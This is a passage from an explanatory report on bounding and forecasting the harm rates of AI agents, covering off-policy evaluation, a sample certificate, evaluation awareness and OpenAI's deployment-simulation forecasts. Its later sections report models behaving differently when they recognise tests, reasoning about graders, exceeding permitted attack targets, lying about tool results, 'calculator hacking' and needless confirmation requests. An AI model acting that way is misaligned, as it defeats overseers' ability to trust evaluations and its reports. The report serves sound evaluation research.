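Suppose unasked changes cause harm 2% of the time on accounts that hold $10,000, and all the uncovered accounts hold $15,000. If that is the nearest covered point and sets the limits, the overall harm rate depends on *L* as follows:

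| Largest change in risk per $1,000 | Risk on the $15,000 accounts | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 1% to 3% | 1.02% to 1.08% |
| 1 point | 0% to 7% | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| 10 points | 0% to 52% | 1.0% to 2.6% |
| 20 points, or no assumption | 0% to 100% | 1.0% to 4.0% |

A different assumption may be easier to defend but narrow the range less. If the evaluator assumes only that risk never falls as the balance rises, the large accounts have a risk of at least 2%. This raises the lower end of the range to 1.05% but leaves the upper end at 4.0%.

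Khan and colleagues tested the smoothness bounds on a Yahoo log in which the site had chosen articles at random. They discarded records to imitate a more selective logging policy, which left 4.3% to 16.8% of visits with missing coverage. With *L* = 1, their intervals were 74% to 92% narrower than the Manski bounds. With larger values of *L*, the intervals consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the random data.

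An evaluator can use the log to rule out an *L* that is too small, but not to confirm that *L* is large enough. In another experiment, the fitted model was compatible with *L* = 2 in 99.5% of samples of 5,000 records, but in only 10.6% of samples of 10,000. Risk could also change faster in the uncovered region than anywhere in the log. Khan and colleagues therefore advise against committing to one value of *L*. The evaluator should start with the claim and work out how much smoothness the claim requires. In the office example, a harm rate of at most 2% requires that at most one in three of the uncovered changes cause harm, which is true if risk rises by no more than about 6.3 points per $1,000. Someone who knows the business can judge whether that is plausible.

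*L* is much harder to judge for text. Khan and colleagues warn that in a space with many dimensions, most points are far apart and the bounds become loose. A small cue can also change an agent's behavior. Suppose an agent usually asks first but acts immediately if a message contains the word "urgent". Two messages that differ only by that word might have embeddings 0.02 apart, while a typical new message is 0.3 away from the nearest logged one. An *L* large enough to allow for the effect of "urgent" also allows any behavior at a distance of 0.3, so the interval is as wide as the Manski bounds. A smaller *L* would narrow the interval by assuming that such cues don't exist.

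The evaluator can partly avoid this by running the agent on the new messages to see what it does, and assuming smoothness only for the consequences of each action. The risk of a wrong change plausibly rises gradually with an account's balance, for example. But testing the agent doesn't help with messages nobody has thought to test, or if the agent acts differently when it recognises a test.

Smoothness can also replace coverage in longer tasks. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) assumes the value function is smooth. With more samples, its relative lower bound rose from −0.13 to 0.85, while the bound from Thomas and colleagues stayed close to zero. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) also reports tighter bounds, but states that they require the true value function to belong to the chosen family of functions. If the assumption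 is false, the narrower interval may not contain the true value.

### Causes that the log leaves out

Now suppose the 100,000 records came from human staff instead of an agent. The staff acted without asking in 10% of requests, often because they recognised the customer's voice on the phone, which the log doesn't record. Those changes were safer than average, so the 2% in the log understates the risk if the new agent acts on other customers' requests without asking. Statisticians call this unmeasured confounding.

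Sensitivity analysis asks how wrong the answer could be if the hidden cause had a given strength. Ek and colleagues measure that strength by a number Γ (gamma), which limits how far the true odds of an action can differ from the odds estimated from the log:

1/Γ ≤ true odds / estimated odds ≤ Γ

The estimated odds of an unasked change are 1 to 9. With Γ = 2, the true odds for any particular request are between 1 to 18 and 2 to 9, which correspond to probabilities of 5.3% and 18.2%. A record's weight then has a range instead of a single value. For an unasked change, it lies between 2.75 and 9.5, and the worst case gives every recorded harm the largest weight it could have. These are the resulting ranges for the office example, before any allowance for chance:

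| Γ | Possible harm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden cause) | 1.05% |
| 1.5 | 0.75% to 1.50% |
| 2 | 0.60% to 1.96% |
| 3 | 0.45% to 2.86% |

More data doesn't narrow these ranges or reveal the true Γ. The evaluator can roughly estimate Γ by leaving out a recorded factor, such as customer type, and checking how much the estimated odds change, but the hidden cause could be stronger than any recorded one.

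Ek and colleagues tested their next-case limits on artificial data with a true Γ of 2. When the evaluator assumed Γ = 1, the limits were wrong too often. They were valid at 2 and very cautious at 3. In the mercury data, raising Γ from 1 to 3 lowered the share of women on the high-seafood diet who could be certified as below the guidance value from about 80% to 50%. On the low-seafood diet, the share stayed at about 95%, so the conclusion that this diet is safer does not depend on assuming that the survey recorded every cause.

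Hidden causes are a bigger problem for longer tasks, which Hongseok Namkoong and colleagues studied in 2020. If Γ = 2 applies separately at every decision, the largest possible weight is about 3.5 times the smallest for one unasked change, and about 240,000 times for ten in a row.

A company can largely avoid the problem by logging the probability with which its software agent chose each action. Chandak and colleagues prove that, with these probabilities, their estimates need no further correction for hidden causes, even if the new policy receives different information. The company can instead store the agent's complete input, including any memory and tool results, and estimate the probabilities later by rerunning the old agent. Neither record is enough if staff sometimes overrode the agent and the log doesn't show when.

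### A model certificate

The evaluator can combine these allowances into a certificate for the office agent. This example uses the log in which 3% of the new agent's changes are uncovered, and splits the 5% chance of error equally between two bounds. The empirical Bernstein inequality limits the covered part's contribution to at most 1.24%. The evaluator measures the uncovered share by running the new agent once on each of the 100,000 logged requests, which gives an upper bound of 3.17%.

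| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 4.5% of requests end in harm, defined as a change that the customer did not want and that costs the customer money within 30 days. |
| Distribution | Single account changes requested through the web form, with the same mix of customers and requests as in the log from January to June. |
| Version | The named model, with its instructions, tools, permissions and sampling settings, each identified by a version number. |
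| Bound | 1.24% for covered actions plus 3.17% for uncovered ones, rounded up from 4.41%. |
| Confidence | 95%, which allows for chance in the log and the test runs. The company selected this agent with separate data. |
| Conditional bound | 2.3%, if at most one in three unasked changes to accounts over $10,000 cause harm. |
| Assumptions | Requests are independent. Each action has the same consequences as before. The log includes the old agent's action probabilities and all harms. The agent acts in use as it did in the test runs. |
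| Not covered | Tasks with several changes, the size of losses, and the risk to any particular customer. |
| What voids it | Any change to the version; a new type of customer or request; an unasked share on large accounts above 3.17%; a new kind of fraud; or evidence that the agent acts differently in tests. |

The 95% does not include the chance that an assumption is false. Thomas and colleagues warn that if the environment changes, guarantees of this kind are only approximate. The definition of harm also needs to match what the log recorded. If the log counted only losses reported within a week, it would not support a claim about losses reported within 30 days.

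Separating the two parts of the bound also helps the company decide what to do next. More than two-thirds of the 4.41% comes from actions that nobody has observed, so collecting another year of logs from the old agent would lower the total only slightly. Steier recommends that when coverage is poor, evaluators report intervals and delay deployment until they can collect more data. The company could run a small trial of unasked changes to large accounts, with staff ready to reverse them. It could also set its database to reject those changes unless the customer has confirmed them. If the agent responds to a rejection by asking the customer, the uncovered share falls to zero and the company can issue a new certificate with a bound of about 1.2%.

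## Agents that can tell a test from real use

The model certificate assumes that the office agent acts in use as it did in the test runs. This is false if the agent acts differently when a request looks like a test. The ability to recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong. An agent that recognises every test but acts the same way regardless is as predictable as one that recognises none.

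Suppose the new office agent always asks first when a request looks like a test, which gives a harm rate of 0.1%. When a request looks real, it acts without asking half the time, which gives 1.05%. If 99% of test requests and 5% of real requests look like tests to the agent, its overall harm rates are:

- in tests: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1.05% = **0.11%**
- in use: 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1.05% = **1.00%**

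The tests underestimate the harm rate by a factor of about nine. The cause is poor coverage. Requests that look real to the agent make up 95% of use but only 1% of the test data. An evaluator who knew which test requests looked real could give each of them a weight of 95 and each of the others a weight of about 0.05. The estimate would then be right on average, although 100,000 tests would give only about as much precision as 1,100 equally weighted ones. But the test records contain only what the agent received and did, and not whether it took a request to be real.

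Evaluation awareness leaves a gap in coverage that is harder to repair than most. In the earlier example of a self-driving car tested with little snow, engineers can identify the gap, look up how often it snows where the car will be sold, and test the car somewhere cold. With evaluation awareness, the missing cases depend on what the agent perceives as a test. Nobody has a list of the cues it responds to, and those cues may change when the company retrains it. Any new case the evaluator writes to fill the gap is another test, which the agent may also recognise. If the tests contained no requests that looked real, and the evaluator assumed nothing about how the agent handles such requests, the Manski range for the harm rate in use would be 95 percentage points wide.

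### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava studies an unsafe model whose outputs differ from a safe model's only on trigger inputs. This setup can represent evaluation awareness if a trigger is any input that looks real to the agent. Triggers make up at most *ε* of test inputs and at least *δ* of inputs in real use. On triggers, the unsafe model's expected harm is higher than the safe model's by *L*, so its expected harm in real use is higher by at least *δL*.

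The evaluator draws *m* test inputs at random. The chance that none of them is a trigger is at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>, and in that case the results fit both models equally well. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is

error ≥ (*δL*/4) × (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>

Suppose one test input in a million is a trigger, 10% of real inputs are, and the unsafe model always causes harm on triggers and never otherwise (*L* = 1). Its harm rate in use is 10%, and the safe model's is zero. After 100,000 random tests, there is still a 90% chance that the evaluator has seen no difference between them, and the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 2.3 percentage points. The bound falls as testing continues:

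| Random tests | Chance of seeing no trigger | Expected error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 2.3 points |
| 1 million | 37% | 0.9 points |
| 3 million | 5% | 0.1 points |

The proof's bound is loose by a factor of two, so the true minimum is twice as high. The model also makes the evaluator's task easier than it would be in practice, because a single trigger is enough to tell the two known candidates apart. A real evaluator who saw one bad result in a million tests would still have to find out how common its cause is in use.

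This bound applies only to evaluators who draw their inputs at random. For evaluators who may query any input, Srivastava's statistical argument gives the weaker bound described earlier. With the same numbers, the guaranteed error under that weaker bound is about 0.00002 percentage points, 100,000 times smaller than for random testing. Srivastava acknowledges that randomly scattered triggers can't by themselves be common in use, which is why the stronger result needs a secret key.

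A certifier should therefore worry less about the theorem if it can produce inputs that the agent takes for real use. A company with saved customer requests is much more likely to manage this than an outside auditor who has to invent them.

Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint from February 2026. The bound for random testing follows from a standard argument and is easy to check, but the paper gives a wrong formula for correcting the errors of a detector that uses a model's internal states to find triggers. If the detector is right 90% of the time, and triggers make up 10% of inputs and are the only inputs that cause harm, the formula gives a harm rate on triggers of 56% when the true rate is 100%. Srivastava says that the bounds describe worst cases and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

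### How recognisable tests are

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also ran two automated monitors on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. One flagged explicit statements that the model was being tested for alignment, or whether it behaves as its developers intend. The other flagged metagaming, any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

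They compared real ChatGPT conversations with simulated deployment, in which the model writes a new reply to a past conversation, and with six groups of traditional tests:

| Source | Labelled as a test | Says it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
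| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private question set) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The detector labelled about one of the 10,000 scheming tests as real use, compared with nearly 95% of actual real use. If the model's behaviour depended on the same judgement, the tests would include about one example of how it behaves when it judges that it is in real use.

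The detector's score shows how well the model can recognize a test when asked about a whole conversation. The model may not have considered whether it was being tested while it was working, and the much lower figures in the third column suggest that it seldom wrote about it. Williams and colleagues found that the detector relied mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

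*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also found that models rely heavily on format to tell tests from real use. It scored 37 openly available models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. On prompts where test-like wording was equally common in tests and ordinary use, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well did no better than guessing.

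This is fairly good news for evaluators. If an agent recognizes tests by their exam format, evaluators can identify the missing cases and write tests that look like ordinary requests. But the models studied were small and medium-sized open models, and more capable ones may use subtler cues.

### Reasoning about the grader

In March 2026, OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study of where this reasoning comes from. They examined part of the training of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, before it had any safety training. During this part, o3 learned to solve difficult tasks by reinforcement learning. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though its training had included no such tasks. On capability tests that share stayed at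 zero, but metagaming increased on both kinds of test.

In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Incentives did matter in another test, where the model learns that its release will be blocked if it scores above a threshold or, in a second version, below it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the first version.

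Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness because it doesn't require the model to decide whether it is in a test. In a test or in real use, a model might follow an instruction because a monitor could catch a violation. Its behavior would then depend on whether it expects anyone to check. Even with perfectly realistic tests, a certifier could misjudge how the agent will behave if the agent expected more checking in the tests than in some parts of real use.

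Safety training had mixed effects on o3. In the records test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In the test where a high score blocks release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, so more metagaming doesn't always go with better behaviour.

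### Whether awareness changes conduct

Researchers can test whether a model's conduct depends on its beliefs about testing by telling it different things about the same request. Nayan and colleagues put 200 harmful requests to 35 models with various framings, and had another model judge the replies. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell by nearly the same amount whether the prompt stated that the situation was real (to 12.2%) or that a grader would assess the reply (to 13.2%).

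Calling a situation hypothetical had the opposite effect in some models and raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one. In a separate experiment with a single model and 2,587 pairs of prompts, outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the task was hypothetical. Ambiguous replies rose by most of that difference, while clear compliance hardly changed.

Nayan and colleagues describe safety benchmark scores as an optimistic upper bound on how safely a model will behave in use. Their averages don't support this as a general claim, since the models were slightly safer when told that the situation was real than when told about a grader. If a hypothetical framing resembles a test, some models behave worse in tests than in use, and a forecast from those tests would be too pessimistic. Statements in a prompt are also an imperfect substitute for the actual difference between testing and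 use, because ordinary users seldom say that their situation is real.

A more direct method is to change the model's internal states while it works. Researchers can find a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes tests from real use, then push the activations along it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's system card (the safety report published with its release), as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). Suppressing the model's representation of being in a test modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic infers that the model may be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in realistic conditions than its tests suggest.

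Anthropic also suggests a more reassuring explanation, in which wondering whether a request is a test is part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. The model may wonder the same about suspicious requests from real users. If so, suppressing that thought would make the model behave worse than it would in real use. An evaluator could try to separate the two explanations by checking how often the model has this thought during real attempts at misuse, and how it then acts.

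The evidence from newer models is inconclusive. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) reports some worrying signs of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading, with "only modest behavioral effects". thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), notes that the model mentioned being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, while results from an automated auditing tool suggested the opposite trend. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic underestimates awareness because monitors of written reasoning can't detect reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

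The dispute over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows that a good test result is harder to interpret when the model may have recognised the test. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible security tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another forum post, replies that in at least half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded, so it probably recognised the test.

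That objection weakens the result but doesn't invalidate it, because Astra also stayed within its limits in the roughly half of runs where it didn't write about grading. Those runs are better evidence, though Astra may have recognised the test in some of them without saying so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

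These results show that some models act differently when they think about tests or graders, but the effect varies in size and doesn't always make test results too favourable. So a certifier can't correct for it by adding a standard margin to every harm rate. The problem can also prevent certification altogether. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

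### Making test inputs realistic

The coverage gap closes if test requests look real to the agent as often as requests in use do. The evaluator doesn't need to know which cues the agent responds to. In the office example, replaying a random sample of real requests would give the same mix as in use, with 5% looking like tests and 95% looking real, so the measured harm rate would also match, at 1.00%.

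Simulated deployment works this way, and the GPT-5.2 figures suggest that it largely succeeds for chat. However, that comparison was favourable because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations. A company testing a new model has to use conversations with an older one, whose style the new model might notice. Williams and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 continued conversations from GPT-5.2, it mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in later real use. These similar rates cover only awareness that the model put into words. The next section discusses whether the method also predicts misbehaviour correctly.

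Agents that use tools are harder to test realistically, because someone has to supply believable results for each action. Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the results for simulated coding work at OpenAI. They then showed pairs of real and simulated work to another model, the judge, and asked it which was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated work for real only 11.6% of the time. After the simulator gained access to the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, examples of past tool results and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. The team tested only one judge and had tuned the simulator against it, so a more capable agent might still tell the difference.

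A test's realism also depends on which records are available. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. To test for rarer harms, evaluators have to choose or construct unusual cases, which agents can more easily recognise as tests.

### Reading the agent's internal states

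A probe is a simple formula that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model represents its situation as a test. With a reliable probe, an evaluator could separate the test runs that looked real to the agent from those that didn't, then compare the harm rates of the two groups.

There is good evidence that probes can detect the distinction. Heidari and colleagues found an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six open models they studied. In tests mainly on two small models, Nayan and colleagues report that probes stayed above 0.98 even on reworded prompts for which the models' own answers were worse than guessing. What the probes detect is less clear. Heidari and colleagues compared ordinary chats with questions from a published honesty test, which differ in subject and style as well as in purpose. Nayan and colleagues cite a finding that probes trained on such comparisons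 mostly track format.

The probes' scores also had little relation to the models' written reasoning. In Heidari and colleagues' study, the correlation between the probe's score for a prompt and how strongly the model's reply showed awareness was never above 0.19, about the same as for random directions in the activations. At least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness. Two certifiers could therefore reach different conclusions if one relied only on the probes and the other only on the written reasoning.

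A good probe also can't make up for a shortage of tests that look real to the agent. Of 100,000 tests of the office agent, 1,000 look real to it. A probe that is right 90% of the time would flag 900 of those as real-looking, along with 9,900 that look like tests. The flagged group would contain about 19 harms, compared with 11 if awareness made no difference, and chance could easily hide a gap of that size. Probes are more useful for checking whether tests designed to be realistic look real to the agent before the evaluator spends money on a large run.

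Changing the agent's internal states avoids the shortage, because the evaluator can make every test look more real to the agent. But a large change can damage the model in other ways, as when one model in Heidari and colleagues' experiments began returning empty replies. An evaluator should therefore also try changes in random directions and confirm that ordinary performance remains intact, as Nayan and colleagues did.

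### Monitoring the agent in use

Counting harms after release avoids the need to imitate real use. If the company had certified the office agent at a 0.11% harm rate from its tests, it would expect about one harm in the first 1,000 real requests and would get about ten. A small first release with staff ready to reverse changes would reveal the error quickly. The company should count harms from complaints and corrected accounts as well as from automated monitors, since an agent that behaves better when it expects a check may behave best where the monitoring is most visible.

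Monitoring detects harm only after it has happened, so it is a poor safeguard against actions too serious to allow even once. For those actions, the remedy described earlier, a database that rejects unconfirmed closures, works whether or not the agent thinks it is in a test.

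## Checking predictions against what happened

Once the new office agent is in use, the company can compare its actual harm rate with the forecast. A single comparison shows little about the forecasting method, because a bad method is sometimes right by luck. Researchers have therefore tested the methods on large sets of problems with known answers. OpenAI has also compared forecasts for several of its models with what those models did after release.

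### Simulated tasks and company records

Voloshin and colleagues tested 33 estimation methods in eight simulated environments, on tasks of two to 1,000 steps. They ran each target policy 10,000 times to find its true value. No method was consistently the best. The most dependable one, which combines fitted Q evaluation with reweighting, performed within 10% of the best method in 30% of the test conditions. Fitted Q evaluation alone did so in 24%, and the most dependable pure reweighting method in 5%.

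Long horizons made every method less accurate, especially those that multiply weights. Methods that rely on a fitted model did better than the others when the log was small and the two policies were very different. Combined methods did better when the recorded situations left out important information. An evaluator knows the horizon and the size of the log but may not know what the records leave out, so these findings don't always show which method to use.

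Justin Fu and colleagues later built a benchmark called DOPE, which includes logs from human demonstrations and hand-written controllers as well as trained policies. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DOPE scores estimators on how far their estimates are from the truth, how well they rank policies, and how much value someone would lose by relying on the policies they rank highest. The survey notes that a ranking may be enough to choose between policies, but judging the cost and danger of deploying one may require an absolute figure. Certifying a harm rate also requires an absolute figure.

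Even rankings become less reliable when the new policies differ more from the logged behaviour. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared policies from three training methods. Two of the methods keep the new policy close to the logged behaviour, and the correlation between estimated and true rankings of their policies was above 0.9 on most tasks. The third allows larger departures, and its policies were much harder to rank on the most difficult tasks.

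Business records provide a more realistic test. Egg reports that off-policy estimates at Adyen correlated strongly with A/B test results, and that a direct method was about 80% accurate against those tests. Adyen's software normally picks the option with the best predicted result, so most of its log has no useful action probabilities. Egg therefore relied on the randomly explored traffic mentioned earlier. The new policies differ greatly from random choice, which made some weights so large that Egg had to clip them.

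Adyen's problem is much easier than certifying an agent because each payment involves one decision, the outcome is common, and the company can try options at random. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026), which also studies single decisions, still calls for controlled live experiments to check how robust off-policy estimates are in more complex settings. A company that uses these estimates to discard candidates that seem weak should also test a few of the discarded ones live. Otherwise, it will never learn how often it discarded a good one.

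### Why the log can't grade the estimates

In most of machine learning, researchers choose between methods by cross-validation. They fit each method on part of the data, score its predictions on the rest, and repeat with different splits. This works because the held-out data contain the right answers. In off-policy evaluation, the right answer is the new agent's harm rate, but every held-out record comes from the old agent. If the office company chose the estimator that best predicted the average outcome in held-out records, it would choose one that returned 0.29%, the old agent's rate.

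Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, offer a partial solution for tasks with one decision:

1. Split the log at random into two parts.
2. Apply the candidate estimator to one part.
3. Apply an unbiased estimator, such as importance weighting, to the other part, and use the result as a stand-in for the truth.
4. Square the difference between the two estimates.
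5. Repeat with many splits, and choose the candidate with the lowest average squared difference, after adding an allowance for chance.

The procedure gives more of the records to the part with the noisier estimator. To test the procedure, Cief and colleagues turned nine public datasets with known labels into decision problems. They report that it chose estimators more accurately than earlier techniques.

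In the office example, importance weighting on half of the 100,000 records has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. That is small enough to reject the faulty model that predicted a harm rate of 0.55%, since the weighted estimate would be close to 1.05%. The check couldn't reliably distinguish an estimator that returned 1.00% from one that returned 1.05%. More splits wouldn't help much, because they all share whatever was unusual about the original log.

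The procedure also has the same coverage problem. If the old agent had always asked first, the importance-weighted stand-in for the truth would be about 0.05%, and the procedure would favour whichever estimator came closest to that wrong figure. For a ten-decision task, the stand-in would be nearly useless, because the whole log provides only about as much information as four equally weighted tasks.

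Longer tasks need a different check. Liu, Zhao and colleagues choose between candidate value functions by their one-step errors. A one-step error is the difference between the value a function gives one situation and the sum of the recorded outcome and the value it gives the next situation. The method multiplies these errors by each candidate's values in turn and averages the products, because squaring the errors would count ordinary chance as a mistake. For the true value function, every average is zero apart from sampling error, so the method chooses the candidate whose largest average is closest to zero.

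The test used a simulated hopping robot, with 15 versions of its world that differed in gravity and 15 that differed in noise. One version stood in for reality and produced a log of 3,200 steps. The task was to use that log to find the version that best predicted how other policies would perform. The new method was the most reliable overall. Comparing each simulator's predicted next state with the recorded one sometimes worked better, but failed badly in noisy worlds. Most methods became less accurate as the share of relevant data in the log fell, and all did when no candidate was close to the truth.

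A company that has already replaced its agent several times can also test estimators on a past replacement. For example, it can apply each estimator to the second agent's log to predict the third agent's harm rate, then see which prediction comes closest to the known rate. Cief and colleagues warn that the best estimator for an old replacement may not be the best for the next one. The test is more convincing if the coming change resembles earlier ones.

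### OpenAI's forecasts

Williams and colleagues ran a test of this kind on four successive models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Deployment simulation, their method, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
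3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the instructions for grading each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies that the grader flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Another language model did the grading, looking for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were misaligned conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

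For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at what the model did in use. These are six of the 20, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Old model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
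| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast of lying about tools is impressive because the rate had tripled, which nobody could have seen in the old model's record. The worst forecast, in the last row, is for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the rate rose. An error that large could lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have delayed.

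Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's usual test of disallowed content, across three releases, two of which they studied in retrospect. Challenging Prompts uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the true rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

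Three of the usual test's six misses were for extremist content, where it recorded no violations by any model and so predicted no change. Without those cases, the simulation would be right in nine of the remaining ten and the usual test in seven. Recording too few failures to measure a rare behaviour is a real weakness of the usual test, but the 92% and 54% exaggerate the difference for the other categories.

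Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling from 1 to 2 the same as one from 100 to 200. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so even a forecast of no change can produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that rates would not change from GPT-5.2.

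### Did the simulation beat assuming no change?

Williams and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance, and the simulation did not outperform the other method for GPT-5.4. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally good, so a small value would have favoured the simulation.

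The score depends heavily on common behaviours, so underestimating made-up facts by a factor of 2.5 was penalised more than underestimating calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Without the made-up facts category, the simulation would have had the better average score. The result therefore shows that 20 categories from one release are too few to establish an advantage, not that the two methods are equally good.

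The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Part of this difference follows from how the groups are defined, because assuming no change is always off by at least 1.5-fold in the first group and by less in the second. The evaluator also can't tell in advance which group a category will fall into. Still, a safety team cares most about large changes, and it can't predict them by assuming that rates will stay the same.

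The history of the analysis also affects how much to trust it. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before looking at the outcomes. Afterwards it found two mistakes that had both favoured the simulation. A programming error had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been, and a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

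| Version of the analysis | *p*, against the old rate | *p*, against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Improved forecasts, outcomes not yet seen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the two mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release showed no statistically significant advantage over either alternative at the usual threshold of 0.05. In the final version, the p-value for the advantage over Challenging Prompts is just below 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Publishing all three versions makes the work more credible. It also shows why a certifier should register a forecast before release and keep the original on record, since even careful people make mistakes that favour their own method.

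### Old conversations and an unfaithful environment

A forecast from replayed conversations can be wrong because the conversations have changed or because the model runs under different conditions from those in real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations after release:

- GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, compared with GPT-5.4 in real use, shows the error from the environment.
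- GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with GPT-5.4 on its own, shows the error from using old conversations.

The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel. If the environment makes a behaviour appear at a quarter of its true rate and the old conversations double that figure, the forecast is half the true rate.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was running the models through different software from that used for real traffic, a mismatch it says it has since fixed. The repaired method has not yet been tested on a later forecast, so the 2.5-fold figure is still hypothetical, and the worst error actually measured is 21-fold.

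An evaluator can check for this problem before release by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model itself, which should reproduce its known rates. If the replay gives 3 cases of some behaviour per 100,000 and real use gave 11, the environment is keeping most cases from appearing, and the forecast for the new model is probably too low as well. The company might scale the forecast up by the same factor if it has reason to think the environment lowers both models' rates equally.

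Using more recent conversations may also improve predictions, because in a typical category the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation.

### What running the new model settles

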